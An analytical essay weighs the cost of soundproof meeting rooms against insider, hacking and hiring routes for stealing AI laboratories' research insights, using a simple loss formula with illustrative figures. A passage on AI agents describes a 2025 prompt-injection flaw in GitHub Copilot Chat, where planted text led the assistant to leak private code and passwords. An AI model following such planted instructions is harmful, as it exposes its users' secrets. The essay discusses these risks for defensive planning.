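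Each group had experience that the other lacked. Former intelligence staff may know of secret operations that would persuade anyone who heard about them. They have also spent their careers in organisations where such rooms are normal and nobody had to justify the cost to investors. Cybersecurity specialists know that companies lose data mostly through stolen passwords and software flaws, but they would seldom learn of a hidden microphone, because it leaves no trace on a network.

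The two groups disagree partly because they are answering different questions. One is whether stopping a state requires an acoustically protected room, and the 2024 estimates suggest that ordinary offices offer little resistance to a determined state. The other is whether a company should spend its next million dollars on such a room. A laboratory where any employee can read the training recipe should not, since a state could get the same information more easily by compromising one account. Both groups could therefore be right about the same laboratory at different stages.

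A second dispute concerned measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture. The experts largely agreed on the facts, and neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular organisation. That also depends on how valuable the organisation's secrets are, so more evidence about microphones would not settle it.

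By contrast, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations were primary risks, and workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority. So even those who considered acoustic rooms essential supported them as an addition to vetting, monitoring and compartmentalization.

All of these opinions predate the discovery at OpenAI. Some of the sceptics might now accept that laboratories need to look for hidden devices, but the discovery gives them little reason to support soundproofing.

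### Choosing a level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but take no position on whether a particular idea should be secret at all. That limit is reasonable for a general framework, but it leaves companies to choose which insights to protect, which is the hardest part of the decision. A company has to weigh how much harm an idea could do, how soon someone else will discover it and the downsides of secrecy.

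RAND's report also does not rank the measures within a level or estimate their costs. A laboratory that can afford only five of the 39 additions at ISL4 this year can't determine from the report whether an acoustic room should be among them. With the missing ratings, a company could have compared the score for internal surveillance with the scores for other routes and started with the worst gaps.

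A company may also choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Such a laboratory would follow the framework without building any soundproof rooms. Anthropic's recommendation that the industry eventually protect weights at roughly SL4 therefore does not commit anyone to acoustic protection.

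The researchers list changes to buildings for acoustic privacy among the ISL4 measures that take a long time to implement, and they advise companies that may need such measures to start early. For ISL5, construction and accreditation could take years and might require government help. A laboratory that is already designing a new office can plan for protected rooms before deciding which conversations need them.

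## Microphones compared with insiders, hacking and hiring

A foreign intelligence service that could no longer listen to a laboratory's meetings could still recruit an insider, break into the laboratory's computers or hire its researchers away.

### Four routes to one secret

| | Hidden microphone | Insider | Hacking | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Someone who can enter the room or get close enough to listen | An employee who knows the method or can open the files | A password, a software flaw or a careless supplier | None, because the researcher comes to the rival |
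| Cost | Little for the device, much more for planting it and collecting recordings | Payment, plus months or years of cultivation | From nothing for an exposed password to $2.5 million for one secret flaw | A high salary |
| Risk of exposure | High during planting and retrieval, low in between | The employee may confess, boast or leave traces in logs | Logs may reveal the theft, but the hackers can stay abroad | The move is visible but usually legal |
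| Completeness | Explanations, plans and accounts of failure, with gaps | Code, documents and a judgement on which results to trust | Code, data, documents and chat | Memory and skill, up to the day the person leaves |
| Ability to direct collection | Only the choice of room and time | Can answer questions | Can search for a subject | Can answer questions, though some answers would be illegal |
| Main defence | Device bans, locked rooms, searches and soundproofing | Vetting, monitoring and compartmentalization | Strong logins, prompt updates and isolated networks | Good pay, and few people who know the whole method |

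Hacking has the widest range of costs. At the low end, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store software, contained an unprotected secret such as a password. At the high end, hackers can buy a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The top price is a quarter of the $10 million available for a standard operation by a leading state. The flaw may also remain useful for years, since RAND found in 2017 that an average of 6.9 years passed between an attacker's discovery of a zero-day and its publication by someone else.

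Hackers can also work from a country that will not extradite them, whereas someone has to carry a microphone into the building. Preparing the device can leave evidence too. The complaint against the OpenAI engineer cites prompts to a chatbot about building a recording device, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

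On most of these counts, a microphone is the worst of the four. Its one advantage over a hacker's search or a handler's questions is that nobody has to know what to ask. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a device left in a room can run continuously and capture an important remark whenever someone makes it. That matters when a rival does not yet know an idea exists. The advantage of hiring is that the new employee can help make the method work.

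These routes overlap. The engineer charged at OpenAI was an insider accused of planting a microphone. Linwei Ding was both an insider and a recruit. A Chinese start-up offered him its top technical job within weeks of his first thefts from Google, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). A state can also send its own people to apply for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in 2026 it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

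Hackers can also eavesdrop by taking over a device that is already in the room. In late 2025 researchers disclosed that a flaw in a Google system for pairing Bluetooth devices let strangers connect to headphones and listen in. A room that keeps such equipment out therefore protects against some hacking as well as against planted devices.

### What a room would save in a year

A protected room prevents a loss only when a microphone would have obtained the secret and no other route would have. A simple formula expresses this:

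$$\text{yearly gain} = V \times a \times r \times (1 - o)$$

*V* is the laboratory's loss if the insight leaks, *a* is the chance that it leaks by audio in a given year, and *o* is the chance that it leaks by another route in the same year. The room reduces *a* by a fraction *r*.

The formula comes from comparing the probability that the information stays secret for the year with and without the room. Without the room, that probability is (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). With the room, the chance of an audio leak falls to *a*(1 − *r*), so the probability is (1 − *a*(1 − *r*))(1 − *o*). The difference is *a* × *r* × (1 − *o*), and multiplying it by *V* converts it to money.

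Suppose that the insight's value, *V*, is $100 million, that *a* is 2 percent and that *r* is 80 percent. *V* comes from a rough estimate by Dario Amodei, and all the other figures in this comparison of costs and benefits are invented. An *r* as high as 80 percent assumes a device ban and a controlled door as well as soundproofing.

The room saves an average of $640,000 a year if *o* is 60 percent and $1.44 million if *o* is 10 percent. It stops microphones equally well in both cases, but it is worth more in the second because a secret protected from microphones is much more likely to stay secret.

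By the same figures, a laboratory would normally work on the other routes first. Without a room, each percentage point it takes off *o* is worth $980,000 a year, more than the room saves when *o* is 60 percent. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, or removing a few hundred people from a project's access list, could plausibly lower *o* by a point for less money.

The formula assumes that a microphone is just as likely to succeed whether or not another route does. Real operations can depart from this assumption in either direction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect an attacker to combine several techniques in one campaign. If every service that bugged the laboratory also hacked it successfully, the room would save nothing. If services used microphones only after everything else had failed, preventing an audio leak would always be useful, and the gain would be $1.6 million whatever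 the value of *o*.

The least certain figure is *a*. RAND estimated in 2024 that a leading state had a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding in a single eavesdropping operation against an ordinary technology company. If the true figure is 70 percent, setting *a* at 2 percent means assuming a state tries about once every 35 years. If the chance of an attempt each year is instead one in ten, *a* rises to 7 percent and the room saves $2.24 million even when *o* is 60 percent. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which attempt rate is closer to the truth.

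### The price of twenty minutes a day

Researchers who use the room have to walk to it, lock away their phones, wait for it to be free and work without their usual laptops. If 50 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to this for 230 working days a year, and an hour of their time is worth $500, the laboratory loses about 3,800 hours, or $1.9 million, a year.

That is more than the room saves at either value of *o*. Each minute lost per day costs about $96,000 a year. At that rate, the room would break even if the researchers lost just under seven minutes a day when *o* is 60 percent, or 15 minutes when it is 10 percent.

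The result changes if the laboratory uses the room only for selected discussions. If ten researchers working on the most valuable method meet there once a week for 46 weeks a year, and each loses 20 minutes per meeting, the lost time costs about $77,000 a year. If these meetings contain half of the information a listener could use, the room removes 40 percent of the audio risk instead of 80 percent.

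| Use of the room | Cost of time | Net result if *o* is 60% | Net result if *o* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers, every day | $1.92 million | −$1.28 million | −$480,000 |
| Ten researchers, once a week | $77,000 | +$243,000 | +$643,000 |

Protecting only the selected meetings gives up half the protection but avoids 96 percent of the lost time. The cost of construction would not reverse this result, because a $600,000 room that lasts ten years costs $60,000 a year before maintenance and searches.

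The room is worth using only if the team chooses the right meetings to hold there and stops discussing the method at its desks. If those meetings contain only a tenth of what a listener could use, the room saves $64,000 a year when *o* is 60 percent, which is less than the cost of the time.

The value of an hour of a researcher's time is also disputable. A researcher who loses 20 minutes may make up for it later in the day, or may lose track of a difficult problem and lose the whole afternoon. A laboratory could learn more by trying the arrangement with one team for a month than by refining the estimate.

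### Software that replaces the listener

Eavesdroppers used to collect more speech than they could process, as the British did at Farm Hall. They also needed listeners who understood the subject.

Free software can now transcribe recorded speech on an ordinary computer. The best public evidence of what an intelligence service can do with such tools concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. According to Reason's *Israel Used Microsoft To Build a Massive Domestic Eavesdropping System* (2025), the unit went from wiretapping tens of thousands of people to recording the calls of millions, and its officers described the aim as "a million calls per hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on a Microsoft server in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of the data was phone calls.

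More than 100,000 people would have to work full-time for a year to listen to 200 million hours. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) summarises reporting by *The Guardian* that the unit used AI to process the calls and identify threats.

A bugged meeting room produces far less. Six hours of talk a day for 230 days comes to 1,380 hours, or about 12 million words. A language model can search the transcript for every remark about a change that saved computation or every mention of a project's codeword. It can also explain unfamiliar terms, so the service needs fewer specialists to recognise a new idea. The service still can't question the speakers through a microphone, but it can now query the transcript.

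This change makes eavesdropping practical for a service that has few English-speaking AI experts. It also reduces the staff time needed to monitor a bugged room where only one meeting in fifty is interesting, since nobody has to listen to the other 49. Both effects raise *a*.

Conversations recorded in a laboratory would be harder to transcribe than the phone calls in the Israeli example. On a phone call, each speaker talks directly into a microphone. A recorder behind a television picks up several people at different distances, sometimes talking at once, along with noise from the ventilation. Software can make mistakes in the new names and numbers that matter most, such as transcribing a training setting of 0.28 as 0.2, and an audio recording doesn't capture equations written on a whiteboard. Even with better software, an attacker would still have to get the device into the room.

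### The same conversation in chat and meeting notes

Laboratories can also use the same transcription tools. Video-meeting software can record a discussion, label each speaker, write a summary and send it to people who were absent. Its transcript may well be better than a spy's because every remote participant has a microphone nearby. The conversation then exists as text on a network, where a hacker can look for it.

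Even when nobody transcribes research discussions, much of what is said gets written down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about extra copies of insights in chat logs, e-mail attachments, shared documents, draft presentations and abandoned code. Outside companies store some of these, so a hacker may be able to read a laboratory's discussions by breaking into the firm that runs its chat service. The theft from OpenAI's internal forum showed that written discussions are a target for theft.

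A year of transcripts from the busy meeting room described above would total only about 75 megabytes, so limits on outgoing data would not stop someone from sending them out.

Stored records therefore raise *o* and reduce the value of a protected room. A cheaper first step is to turn off automatic transcription for the laboratory's most sensitive meetings and delete old chat. On the invented figures, this would be worth more than the room if it lowered a 60 percent chance of a leak by even one percentage point.

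Deleting records makes it harder for researchers to find out why a team rejected an idea and for new staff to learn from old discussions. Investigators may also need the records after a leak. A laboratory could keep a short record of each decision on a restricted system and discard the full transcript. This would preserve most of the usual benefit and give a hacker less to read.

Meeting notes can leave out the reasoning behind a decision. Someone may write only "use the second option" after five people spent an hour explaining what that option was and why the first had failed. A hacker who stole the notes would miss that explanation, but a microphone in the room would capture it. Meetings are more useful to an eavesdropper when the team writes less down, so a laboratory that deletes its records for security has more reason to protect its meeting rooms.

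### When AI agents do the research

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. An agent takes its instructions as text, writes code, runs experiments and records the results. If it finds a better training method, the first description of that method is in a log, and nobody may have discussed it aloud.

The trend is likely to continue. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research as a primary use case for the strictest level of protection. It cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and argues that the most capable models will then be worth more for research inside the company than for serving customers, which would give foreign states a stronger reason to steal from it.

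Automation makes the logs a better target than the meeting room and creates new ways to reach them. An internal coding assistant may have permission to read more of the company's code than any single employee, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it could reveal a restricted method to someone who merely asks for help. Outsiders may be able to exploit such tools too. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects by placing instructions in text that the assistant read.

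No one appears to have published a measurement of how much less researchers talk when agents do more of the work. Researchers may well talk less about code and settings, but they still have to agree on what the agents should try next, decide whether a surprising result is real and explain it to colleagues.

The conversations that remain could be unusually informative. Suppose that agents run 1,000 experiments in a week, three succeed, and the researchers spend their weekly meeting on those three. A thief with the logs of all 1,000 could use AI to find the successes, but would not necessarily know which results the team had since come to doubt. Someone listening to the meeting would hear which results the team had picked out and which it doubted. The meeting would also be short and easy to schedule, so protecting it would take little of the researchers' time.

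The value of a protected room depends largely on how well the laboratory guards its logs. Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI-run experiments take place in confined environments on a network with no outside connection. In a laboratory that achieved this, the logs would be hard to hack, and the researchers who discuss them could become the easier target. If the logs are on an ordinary company network, a protected room would protect only a spoken summary of what a hacker could read in full.

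Faster research would also shorten the useful life of each secret. A laboratory loses less from a leaked method if rivals' AI agents could rediscover it in two months than if they would need a year.

### A state that is already inside

Critics of protected rooms can argue that a leading state has probably broken into the laboratories already. Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading AI developer could stop the most capable state attackers. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in October that he was 90 percent certain that China had spies inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If *o* were 90 percent, the room in the earlier example would save only $160,000 a year.

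Coxon's estimate does not justify that value of *o*. It is one person's opinion, given on a podcast, about whether there is a spy somewhere in the company. A spy on the team that builds the chatbot's billing system may never learn how another team trains models. For *o* to be 90 percent, the spy or hacker would have to reach the particular insight the room protects. That is quite likely in a company where most employees can read most documents, and much less likely in one that has divided its research into compartments.

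The argument also treats all foreign states as one. A service with excellent hackers may have no use for a microphone, while another may lack good hackers but know an employee willing to carry a recorder. Prosecutors' allegations about Saudi Arabia would fit the second case, although no court has accepted them. If China had already stolen a method, a laboratory would still lose something when another country obtained it, but the formula counts the loss only once and so understates the room's value to a company with several rivals.

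Another objection is that someone who can get into an office to plant a microphone can often collect secrets without one. In a 2016 experiment described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, testers entered 46 companies in eight countries and tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half of the time in under 15 minutes. Looking at a screen leaves nothing behind for a security team to find, but it reveals only what is on display during the visit.

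Supporters of protected rooms can reply that a state shut out of the network will look for another way in, and there is evidence that attackers do this. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software from a 15-year period that used USB devices to reach computers with no network connection. Their makers responded to isolated networks by finding ways to get something physically inside. A microphone would serve the same purpose against a laboratory that had isolated its research computers.

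The laboratories are trying to close the other routes. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and restricted areas in its offices, while Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company develops its most advanced AI. If such measures cut *o* from 60 to 10 percent, and spies responded by doubling their use of microphones, the room's yearly gain would rise from $640,000 to $2.88 million, enough to pay for the time of all 50 researchers.

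Protecting the meeting room may also lead a spy service to offer an employee a larger bribe. If *o* starts at 10 percent, a rise of about one and a half percentage points would cancel the room's entire benefit, so a laboratory that builds a room and leaves its vetting unchanged could end up no safer than before.

Pushing a spy towards another route still helps the defender, because the spying may be easier to detect. An employee may report an offer of money, and a hacker may leave traces on the network, whereas a recorder may leave none.
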